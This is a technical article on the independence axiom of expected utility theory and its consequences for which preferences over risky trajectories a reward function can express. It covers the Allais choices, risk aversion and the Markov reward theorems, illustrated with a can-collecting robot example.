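# The independence axiom and reward functions: risk attitudes, Allais and Ellsberg choices, and what they mean for modelling goals

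## Expected reward, lotteries and the independence axiom

The independence axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a gamble between A and a third option C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. The axiom is part of the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, in which a consistent chooser ranks gambles by a probability-weighted average of numbers assigned to the outcomes.

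Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward, relies on the same kind of average. Its agents aim for the highest expected total reward, and any ranking of options by such an expectation obeys independence. Many people violate independence in the choice problems that Maurice Allais devised in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, choosing in ways that no such average can reproduce. Anyone who wants to write a goal as a reward function, or to infer one from human choices, therefore needs to know what the axiom commits them to.

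### From a policy to a lottery

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. As Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe it, the agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. Transition probabilities fix how likely each next state and reward are, and they depend only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and it is really a demand on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

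$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

A policy, finally, gives the probability of each action in each state.

One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. Searching brings in more cans than waiting for people to hand them over, but it drains the battery, and if the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, for a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto leave most of the other quantities as symbols, so suppose that a search yields 2 cans and a wait yields 1. A search on a high battery is equally likely to leave it high or low, and a search on a low battery has a one-in-five chance of ending in a rescue with no cans. The robot starts with a high battery and acts twice, without discounting.

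A bold policy always searches, while a cautious policy searches when the battery is high and waits when it is low. Under the bold policy, the first search collects 2 cans, and the run can then go three ways: the battery stays high and the second search succeeds (probability 0.5), the battery drops but the second search still succeeds (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4), or the battery drops and then runs out (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The cautious policy has two equally likely outcomes.

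| Policy | Return −1 | Return 3 | Return 4 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Each row is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. Strictly speaking the outcomes are trajectories, the full sequences of what the agent observes and does in one run, and the table groups them by return. The recipe is general. Given the starting state, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's and the environment's probabilities along the way:

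$$\Pr(a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots \mid s_0) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery over trajectories. In the example, an agent that maximizes expected return is indifferent between the two policies, even though their lotteries are quite different and many people would care which one they got.

Richard Sutton generalized this way of posing tasks into the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is maximizing the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single received number, the reward. This looks harmless in simple cases. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes. The hypothesis is much bolder as a claim about all goals, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024)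 counts it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) turned the hypothesis from a slogan into a claim one can prove or refute. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories (trajectories). The relation does not depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries an agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length of history onward, its lottery is always at least as good. Under the hypothesis, every such preference relation has a reward function and a discount for which expected cumulative reward ranks the policies in the same order. Whether this is true depends first on whether an expected value can represent the preferences, which is the question von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed.

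### The four axioms and their theorem

Write $A \succsim B$ for "A is at least as good as B", and $pA + (1-p)C$ for the lottery that runs A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. In the form that Bowling and colleagues use, the axioms are these:

- Completeness. For any A and B, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- Transitivity. If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
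- Independence. For any A, B and C and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- Continuity. If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ at which $pA + (1-p)C$ is exactly as good as B.

Completeness lets a chooser be indifferent between two outcomes but requires some judgement about them, which is a real restriction if, as some philosophers hold, values such as justice and mercy cannot be compared. Continuity fails for anyone who regards some outcome as infinitely bad. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works through a case where an outcome is so unsafe that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other consideration, so no $p$ below 1 makes the gamble acceptable. The paper also cites a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner that drops continuity and keeps the other three axioms. Each outcome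 then gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the chooser compares the expected values entry by entry, moving to the next entry only to break a tie. The chooser still averages over probabilities, so the averaging does not come from continuity.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that $A \succsim B$ exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. Another function $\tilde{u}$ represents the same preferences exactly when $\tilde{u} = au + b$ for some positive $a$. The origin and unit of utility are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of utility differences are the same for all these functions, so if the step from one outcome to a second is twice the step from the second to a third under one function, it is twice as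 large under all of them.

The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* constructs the utility function from lotteries that yield the best outcome with probability $t$ and the worst otherwise. Independence implies that a higher $t$ is always better. Continuity guarantees that for any lottery A there is a value of $t$, called $U(A)$, at which the chooser is indifferent between A and the best–worst lottery. If A and B are mixed in proportions $a$ and $1-a$, independence allows each to be replaced by its matching best–worst lottery without changing how good the mixture is. The result is itself a best–worst lottery, and its chance of the best outcome is $aU(A) + (1-a)U(B)$, so the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. An outcome has utility 0.8 on this scale if the chooser is indifferent between it and a lottery with an 80% chance of the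 best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst.

### Independence as a cancellation rule

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom with a choice between two coins that have the same bias. One gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Under independence, you must prefer the first coin if and only if you prefer an apple to a banana, whatever bias the coins share. Tails gives you chocolate either way, so the coins differ only in which fruit you get on heads.

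Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives the same argument with lotteries as the prizes and observes that it is prescriptive, meaning that it gives a reason why people ought to choose consistently. Economists still relied on it when they adopted expected utility as a description of how people do choose, and evidence against that description has accumulated ever since. One weakness of the argument is its assumption that what you would have got on tails doesn't affect how you feel about what you get on heads.

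In symbols the chocolate drops out. If $V$ is an expected utility, then

$$V(pA + (1-p)C) - V(pB + (1-p)C) = p\,[V(A) - V(B)],$$

and since $p$ is positive the left side has the same sign as $V(A) - V(B)$, whatever C may be. Shakerinava and colleagues call independence a cancellation law for this reason. Expected return is one such $V$, so every ranking of policies by expected return passes the test automatically.

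Many reinforcement learning algorithms maximize expected return plus a bonus for randomness in the agent's own choices, which helps it explore. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that this entropy bonus breaks independence at every point where the agent chooses. If two actions are worth 1 each, a lottery between them is also worth 1, but with the bonus at unit strength the agent values a free choice between them at $1 + \ln 2$, or about 1.69. Pitis reconciles the bonus with expected utility by applying independence only to chance, meaning randomness that the environment imposes, and interpreting the extra 0.69 as the value of having a choice. This repair is reasonable, but it means choosing to narrow the axiom's scope.

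### The probability triangle

When there are only three possible outcomes, a drawing can show the whole content of the axiom. The outcomes are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, from worst to best. Since their probabilities sum to one, two of them are enough to describe a lottery. The horizontal axis shows $p_1$, the chance of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows $p_3$, the chance of the best. Every lottery is then a point in a right-angled triangle. The right angle at the lower left represents getting the middle outcome for certain, the top corner the best, and the lower-right corner the worst. Moving up or to the left always gives a better lottery.

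An indifference line joins lotteries that are equally good. For an expected-utility maximizer it consists of all the points at which

$$u(x_1)\,p_1 + u(x_2)\,(1 - p_1 - p_3) + u(x_3)\,p_3 = k$$

for some constant $k$. The probabilities enter only as plain multipliers, so this is the equation of a straight line. Its slope, which the economics teaching site EconPort also gives, is

$$\frac{u(x_2) - u(x_1)}{u(x_3) - u(x_2)}.$$

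Because $k$ does not appear in the slope, all the lines are parallel.

Independence gives the same picture without using utilities. If A and B are equally good, then every mixture of the two is as good as either, so the segment between them is a straight indifference line. Mixing A and B with the worst outcome at the same odds moves both points the same fraction of the way towards the lower right corner, so the segment between them shrinks but keeps its direction. By independence the two new lotteries are also equally good, so the new segment is an indifference line parallel to the first.

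This restriction is so tight that, as Machina notes, the slope of one indifference curve is enough to know an expected-utility maximizer's preferences over the entire triangle. It is also easy to test by offering people two pairs of lotteries whose connecting segments are parallel and checking whether anyone picks the safer lottery in one pair and the riskier lottery in the other, as in the Allais choices.

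The robot's three returns, −1, 3 and 4, fit in such a triangle. The cautious policy is at $(0, 0.5)$ and the bold policy is at $(0.1, 0.9)$, so the line through them has slope 4. For someone who cares only about expected return, the indifference lines also have slope (3 − (−1)) / (4 − 3) = 4, so the two policies tie.

### Risk aversion as a concave utility

Expected utility began as a way to account for people's caution about gambles. Machina describes a game that Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 1 dollar if that takes one toss, 2 dollars if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that people judge a gamble by the expected worth of the money to them rather than the expected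 amount, and that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. For someone with logarithmic utility and 50,000 dollars of wealth, the game is worth about 9 dollars.

A utility function with such diminishing increments is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. Someone with a concave utility never prefers a gamble to a sure payment of its expected value, which economists call risk aversion. Suppose the robot's owner values a return of $g$ at $\sqrt{g+1}$. The returns −1, 3 and 4 then have utilities 0, 2 and about 2.24. The bold policy has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2.24, or about 2.01, and the cautious policy has 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.24, or about 2.12. So the owner prefers the cautious policy, even though the two have the same expected return. In the triangle, the owner's indifference lines have a slope of roughly 8.5 instead of 4. Steeper lines mean greater risk aversion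 because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains, the chooser needs a larger rise in the chance of the best outcome to make up for a given rise in the chance of the worst.

All of this is consistent with independence. The owner still assigns a fixed number to each return and takes the average, so the steeper lines are still straight and parallel. If both policies are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportion, the owner still prefers the cautious one.

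A reward function can express this caution too, provided that it may look back over the run. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition $t$ after a history $h$ as the change in utility that it brings about:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with $t$ added at the end. Summed over a run, everything cancels except the utility of the whole trajectory minus the utility of the empty one. For the robot's owner the first search earns 0.73. After it, a second successful search earns 0.50, a wait earns 0.27 and a rescue costs 1.73. The expected totals are about 1.01 for the bold policy and 1.12 for the cautious one, in the same order as before. The price is memory, since in a longer run the same two cans would earn less the more the robot had already brought in. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, cannot in general do this,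 and Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about time, before they can guarantee that one exists.

A reward function with full memory can express any preferences that satisfy the four axioms, whether cautious or reckless. Two questions remain. Which preferences over risky courses of events does independence prevent any reward function from expressing, even one that remembers the entire run? And when people break the axiom, does that count against using reward to model human goals or the objectives of artificial agents? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it, so the second question is partly about whether people who break the axiom are making a mistake. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct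 from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes only that the goal itself can be rationally expressed. But that assumption is itself in dispute when a person has thought an Allais choice through and stands by it.

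## How to check whether a reward function can express a ranking of risky trajectories

Suppose someone has ranked a set of lotteries over trajectories and wants a reward function whose expected total gives the same ranking. They can check whether one exists by defining what counts as an outcome, then testing the ranking against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If the ranking passes, some reward function that depends on the trajectory's full history will work. For a Markov reward to work, the ranking must also satisfy an axiom about time. The Allais choices violate independence, one of the four axioms, so letting the reward depend on more of the history doesn't help.

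### Step 1: fix what counts as an outcome

An outcome has to include everything the ranking may depend on. Bowling and colleagues define an outcome as a finite history of observations and actions, and the observations don't have to be the agent's own. For example, the owner of the can-collecting robot may care whether it blocks a fire exit, even if its sensors don't register exits. Each outcome is then a sequence of the owner's observations, and the robot receives the reward as a number.

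Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise keep the value of a trajectory separate from its probability. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a trajectory alone doesn't determine how to judge it. If the agent risked ending up in a difficult region but got past it, one could judge the trajectory by what did happen or by what could have happened. Pitis therefore ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, in which all the uncertainty still lies ahead. Pitis admits that such preferences are hard to observe, since an agent only ever chooses between policies that start from its current state.

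Two policies that produce the same lottery over outcomes must rank equally, however the outcomes are defined. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that breaks this rule. A designer accepts one policy and rejects another, although the two differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can separate them, because the agent collects the same rewards under both. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the link between policies and outcomes, not to any of the axioms. A designer who cares about what the agent would have done in the unreached state has to include that in the outcomes.

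### Step 2: test the four axioms

If the ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, it has a utility function $u$ on trajectories. The history-based reward $r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$ then sums over a run to the utility of the whole trajectory minus a constant, so expected total reward ranks lotteries the same way expected utility does.

Conversely, any reward that can depend on the history, with any form of discounting, gives each trajectory a single total, so the ranking it produces is an expected-utility ranking and satisfies all four axioms. For trajectories of finite length, a history-based reward can therefore express a ranking exactly when that ranking satisfies the four axioms.

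Bowling and colleagues note that computing such a reward generally requires remembering the complete history, which a bounded agent, or even a bounded observer, may be unable to do. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction for rewards computed from a numerical encoding of the trajectory so far, and assumes that each partial trajectory has a different encoding. If two histories with different utilities had the same encoding, the differences would no longer add up to the right total.

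*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. One of them is an arbitrary function from trajectories to numbers, averaged over the lottery, which is what a history-based reward amounts to. The paper proves that this can express no more than a nonlinear function of an ordinary discounted return, averaged in the same way. The proof uses Markov rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so the nonlinear function can assign each trajectory any value. Such a function may vary sharply between nearby returns, so the result shows what can be specified in principle but may be of little use for training.

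Nobody can ask a person about every possible lottery, but a finite list of choices is easy to check. If someone strictly prefers A to B, the utilities must satisfy

$$\sum_x [A(x) - B(x)]\, u(x) > 0,$$

where $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ are the probabilities of outcome $x$. The only unknowns are the utilities, and they enter linearly. Looking for a utility function therefore means solving a system of linear inequalities, one for each choice, which a computer can do quickly even for long lists. When there is no solution, one can always multiply some of the inequalities by positive numbers and add them up so that everything cancels and leaves 0 > 0. That sum is a short proof that no reward over these outcomes fits the choices.

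Subramani and colleagues give a simple goal that violates independence. Someone wants a particular trajectory to occur with a probability of at least one half, and doesn't care how far above one half it goes. A lottery with a 60% chance of the trajectory is then better than one with a 40% chance. Mix each of them half and half with a lottery in which the trajectory never occurs, and the chances fall to 30% and 20%. Both mixtures miss the threshold, so they tie, although independence requires the first to remain better. A reward function can't express this goal because any extra reward for the trajectory makes every increase in its probability an improvement, including increases above one half.

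Limits on an average cause the same problem. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes one expected total while keeping others within bounds. Bowling and colleagues observe that such objectives can violate both independence and continuity. For example, the robot might have to bring in as many cans as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above.

| Lottery | Expected cans | Expected safety score |
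|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A beats B because B breaks the safety rule. When each is mixed with C, both mixtures meet the rule, and the one containing B wins because it brings in more cans. Continuity also fails, because if an option only just meets the rule, mixing in any amount of an option that breaks it makes the mixture unacceptable.

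### Step 3: test whether the reward can be Markov

For the further axiom, Bowling and colleagues first show how to compare the sizes of preferences without using utilities. Suppose that A is better than B by $\alpha$ times as much as C is better than D. In utilities,

$$u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,[u(C) - u(D)], \quad\text{so}\quad u(A) + \alpha u(D) = u(B) + \alpha u(C).$$

Dividing by $1 + \alpha$ turns each side into the expected utility of a mixture. The comparison of sizes then becomes the claim that two lotteries are equally good, which we can ask a person about directly.

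Now let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery in which the transition $t$ happens first and A follows. *Temporal γ-indifference* is the condition that every transition $t$ has a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, with $q = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$ and for all lotteries A and B,

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A,$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". In other words, putting $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by $\gamma(t)$, and this factor depends on $t$ alone.

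When $\gamma(t) = 1$, a fair coin decides which of two futures you get, and you choose beforehand which one $t$ would precede. You face $t with probability one half either way, so your choice only affects which future is delayed by a step. The axiom requires you to be indifferent, even if one future is far better than the other.

By the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues, a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$, each depending only on the transition, such that the utility with $u(\varepsilon) = 0$ for the empty history $\varepsilon$ obeys

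$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The main direction of the proof is short. The first four axioms give a utility function $u$, which can be shifted so that the empty history has utility 0. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the one-step history $t$. Substituting the history $h$ for A and the empty history for B in the axiom, taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by $1 + \gamma(t)$ gives $u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where $u(\varepsilon) = 0$. Applying this equation repeatedly along the history turns utility into a discounted sum of Markov rewards, which are unique up to a positive scale factor. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

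In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) stress that the result depends on choices about how to connect rewards with preferences. One is the rule that compares policies from some length of history onward, which they call one natural view among others.

To apply the test to a known utility, solve the equation for the discount:

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot h) - u(t)}{u(h)}.$$

The formula must give the same answer for every $h$ with non-zero utility. The preferences of the robot's owner, who values a return of $g$ at $\sqrt{g+1}$, fail this test. Shifting the utility to $\sqrt{g+1} - 1$ makes an empty run worth 0. If $t$ is a search that brings in 2 cans and a wait worth 1 can follows, the formula gives $(\sqrt{4} - \sqrt{3})/(\sqrt{2} - 1)$, or about 0.65. If another successful search follows instead, it gives $(\sqrt{5} - \sqrt{3})/(\sqrt{3} - 1)$, or about 0.69. No single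 factor fits both cases, so no Markov reward represents the owner's preferences, although a history-based one does. A Markov reward can represent them if the state also records the number of cans so far, because the latest transition then includes the only part of the history that matters.

### Three versions of the time axiom

Pitis had derived the same equation in 2019, with a factor that depends on the state and the action. Pitis added three axioms to the usual four: policies that generate the same process must be equally good, a plan that is better before an action must still be better after the agent has taken it, and events far enough in the future must hardly matter. The factor may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

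Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need only one additional axiom, *memorylessness*. For lotteries L and M that start in the state where a trajectory $\tau$ ends,

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \quad\text{if and only if}\quad L \succsim M.$$

Under strict memorylessness, what has already happened may change how much you care about the difference between two futures, but not which one you prefer. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier, $\gamma(t)$, on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to their axiom without the upper limit of 1 on $\gamma(t)$, except that strict memorylessness forbids a multiplier of 0, which would make all futures equally good. Shakerinava and colleagues later amended the memorylessness axiom to allow 0, treating such transitions as terminal events.

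Suppose a different owner values each further can half as much as the one before, so that a return of $g$ has utility $1 - 2^{-g}$. A search that brings in 2 cans then has a reward of 0.75 and a multiplier of 1/4. Two such searches in a row are worth 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375, which equals $1 - 2^{-4}$, the utility of 4 cans. This owner is risk-averse, but a Markov reward can still express their preferences over runs without accidents. A rescue, which lowers the return by 3, has a reward of −7 and a multiplier of 8. These numbers satisfy memorylessness but violate temporal γ-indifference, because the multiplier of 8 exceeds the limit of 1.

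A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Take any two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that end in the state where L and M begin, and any other lotteries N and K. Compare a gamble that yields $\tau_1 \cdot L$ with probability $p$ and N otherwise with a gamble that yields $\tau_1 \cdot M$ with probability $p$ and K otherwise. Additivity requires the preference between the gambles to stay the same when $\tau_2$ replaces $\tau_1$ in both. The past therefore cannot change even the strength of the preference between L and M, because that could change which gamble is preferred. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that every multiplier can then be 1, and Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity matches their own axiom with $\gamma(t) = 1$ throughout.

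Memorylessness allows a trajectory made of two better parts to rank below one made of two worse parts, but additivity does not. For example, a task might have two ways in and two ways out. The first way in has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the second has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The ways out are worth 10 and 9. The better way in followed by the better way out has a utility of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while the worse way in followed by the worse way out has a utility of 0 + 1 × 9 = 9.

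Some goals satisfy a still stronger condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call path-obliviousness. Under this condition, each state can be given a number so that a trajectory's utility is the number for its last state minus the number for its first. Chess and freestyle swimming fit because only the result counts, whereas gymnastics doesn't because the manner of getting there also counts.

If continuity is the only one of the four axioms that fails, Hausner's ordered lists of numbers also apply to sequences. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if memorylessness holds too, each event has a list of rewards, and a matrix in place of the multiplier. In their example, a safety-first agent gives up a high reward to reduce its chance of harm, but goes for the high reward from another state where both directions are equally safe.

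### The Allais choices as two environments

In this example, an agent presses either the left or the right button on a machine and ends up in one of three states, in which it has nothing, $1 million or $5 million. The machine has two versions, with the same states and buttons but different transition probabilities.

| Environment | Button | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
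| First | Right | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Second | Left | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Second | Right | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Many people would press left in the first environment, taking the certain million, and right in the second, where a large chance of nothing is unavoidable and 10% of 5 million looks better than 11% of 1 million. Write $u(0)$, $u(1M)$ and $u(5M)$ for the total reward that goes with each result. In the first environment, the expected total for left minus the expected total for right is

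$$u(1M) - [0.89\,u(1M) + 0.10\,u(5M) + 0.01\,u(0)] = 0.11\,u(1M) - 0.10\,u(5M) - 0.01\,u(0).$$

In the second it is

$$[0.11\,u(1M) + 0.89\,u(0)] - [0.10\,u(5M) + 0.90\,u(0)] = 0.11\,u(1M) - 0.10\,u(5M) - 0.01\,u(0).$$

The two right-hand sides are identical. Pressing left in the first environment requires this quantity to be zero or positive, and strictly preferring right in the second requires it to be negative, so no three numbers can satisfy both requirements.

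No amount of caution makes an expected-reward maximizer switch sides between the two machines. Set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(5M) = 1$. If $u(1M)$ is above 10/11, the agent presses left on both machines, and if it is below 10/11, it presses right on both. This holds even if the machine runs for a hundred steps and each reward depends on everything so far, because as long as the three results are the only outcomes, each still has a single total reward.

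The independence axiom explains why the two expressions agree. Both buttons offer an 89% chance of 1 million on the first machine and an 89% chance of nothing on the second. In the remaining 11%, the left button on either machine gives 1 million for certain, and the right gives a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. This is the *common consequence* pattern, since only the consequence the buttons share changes between the machines.

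The argument holds only if neither the button nor the offer counts as part of the outcome. A history, as Bowling and colleagues define it, includes the agent's actions and observations, so it includes the button pressed and, if the person reads the odds on a screen, the offer too. Suppose the button does count. Let a million be worth 1 after either button, 5 million 1.05, nothing after the left button 0, and nothing after the right button 0.1. On the first machine, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.89 + 0.105 + 0.001 = 0.996. On the second, left is worth 0.11 and right is worth 0.105 + 0.09 = 0.195. This reward function fits the usual choices, left on the first machine and right on the second, but it gives a small reward for ending up with nothing after pressing right. If the offer counts as well, the two machines have no outcomes in common, and for any pair of choices there is a reward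 function that fits. It is disputed whether such a full description of outcomes still fairly represents what the person wants.

The *common ratio* pattern works in much the same way. The first choice is between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The second is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, so both winning probabilities are a quarter of what they were. People often take the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000. The advantage of the safer option in the first choice is

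$$u(3000) - 0.80\,u(4000) - 0.20\,u(0),$$

and in the second choice it is

$$0.25\,u(3000) + 0.75\,u(0) - 0.20\,u(4000) - 0.80\,u(0) = 0.25\,[u(3000) - 0.80\,u(4000) - 0.20\,u(0)].$$

As an environment, the second choice is the first one behind a gate that ends the run with nothing three times out of four. The gate cuts the difference in expected reward between the two options to a quarter but doesn't change its sign, so again no reward over the sums of money fits both choices.

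### One optimal policy or a whole ranking

A reward can still make an agent press the desired buttons. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that you can induce any given deterministic policy with a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. One such reward makes an agent press left on the first machine, and another makes it press right on the second. The impossibility arises only when a single reward, defined over the results, has to work for both machines.

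A goal usually involves more than which policy is best. Abel and colleagues discuss a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. The task of reaching the goal as fast as possible does not distinguish walking into the fire from standing still, though most designers would care a good deal about the difference. They therefore consider richer tasks, in which the designer marks a set of policies as acceptable, ranks the policies, or ranks the trajectories. For each kind, they prove that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express. They also give algorithms that take a finite environment and a task and, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, either return a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists.

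One of these impossible tasks doesn't involve risk. Suppose that an agent always passes through two states and picks action 1 or action 2 in each. The designer accepts only the two policies that choose different actions in the two states. With a Markov reward, the value of a policy is one number for its first choice plus another for its second. The values of the two acceptable policies therefore have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher values than the unacceptable ones. A history-based reward can express the task by giving 1 if the second action differs from the first. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of Markov rewards to the task's violation of temporal γ-indifference, since the first action reverses the preference over the second.

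Whether a wrong ranking below the top matters depends on how close an agent gets to the best policy. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because training often falls short of an optimum, and a reward that orders the imperfect policies correctly is then likely to be the better guide. Pitis proves how little agreement at the top guarantees. For any utility that satisfies the seven axioms and has an optimal policy, and any fixed discount $\gamma$ below 1, the reward

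$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$$

makes the same policy optimal and gives it the correct value in every state. Here $U^*(s,a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $s'$ is the next state.

A reward function that gives the right optimal policy can still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path, worth 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. With a discount of 0.9, the reward that gives the right optimal policy assigns −30 to staying on the high path and −20 to staying on the middle path, even though the high path is better. The same reversal occurs for every fixed discount below 1. The original utilities satisfy all seven axioms, so the fixed discount causes the reversal, and a discount that varies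 with the state and action removes it. With the fixed-discount reward, an agent that never finds the low path would learn to prefer the middle path to the high one.

### What each failure rules out

Each row of the table is for rankings that pass the tests in the rows above it. "Memorylessness" means the amended version, which allows terminal events.

| Condition that fails | Rewards that cannot express the ranking | What can still work |
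|---|---|---|
| Policies with the same lottery over outcomes rank equally | Any reward over those outcomes | A reward over a fuller description of outcomes |
| Completeness | Any reward that is meant to leave the same options unranked | A reward that agrees with the comparisons the chooser does make, if some utility fits them |
| Transitivity | Any reward | Only a reward for a revised ranking |
| Independence (Allais, common ratio, probability thresholds) | Any reward over those outcomes, Markov or history-based, with one number per step or a prioritized list | An objective other than expected total reward, or a different description of outcomes |
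| Continuity (an infinitely bad outcome) | Any reward with one number per step | A list of rewards in order of priority |
| Memorylessness (the owner with utility $\sqrt{g+1}$) | Any Markov reward, even with multipliers above 1 | A history-based reward, or a Markov reward on a state that records the relevant history |
| Temporal γ-indifference (the owner with utility $1 - 2^{-g}$, once rescues can occur) | A Markov reward with discounts between 0 and 1 | A Markov reward with some multipliers above 1 |
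| Additivity | A plain sum of Markov rewards | A Markov reward with discounting |

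## How to tell ordinary risk aversion from a violation of independence

Most people would rather have a sure 50 than a 5% chance of 1,000, although the expected amounts are equal. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses this pair to introduce risk aversion. The choice isn't evidence against independence, because anyone with a concave utility for money makes it. Any single strict preference between two different lotteries fits some utility function, so detecting a violation takes at least two choices. The first is between the original options, and the second is between the same options after each is mixed with the same third lottery at the same odds. If the preference flips, it violates independence.

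The same test sorts the objectives that researchers give to risk-averse agents.

| Objective | Does the ranking obey independence? | Reward over the original outcomes that expresses the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | A Markov reward |
| Expected exponential utility of an undiscounted return | Yes | A Markov reward with a separate multiplier for each transition |
| Expected value of another curved utility, such as $\sqrt{g+1}$ | Yes | A reward that depends on the total so far |
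| Mean return minus its variance | No | None |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst given fraction of cases | No | None |
| Highest average return subject to a limit on another average | No | None |

### Caution that depends on the past

Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery and a search now succeeds 85% of the time. Success brings in 2 cans, and failure requires a rescue, which subtracts 3 from the return. Waiting yields 1 can for certain. The owner values a return of $g$ at $\sqrt{g+1}$. If the return so far is 2, searching has an expected utility of $0.85\sqrt{5} + 0.15 \times 0$, or about 1.90, and waiting has $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so the robot should wait. If the return so far is 10, searching has an expected utility of about 3.49 and waiting has about 3.46, so it should search. The battery is low in both cases, so a policy that depends only on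 the battery level can't make the better choice in both.

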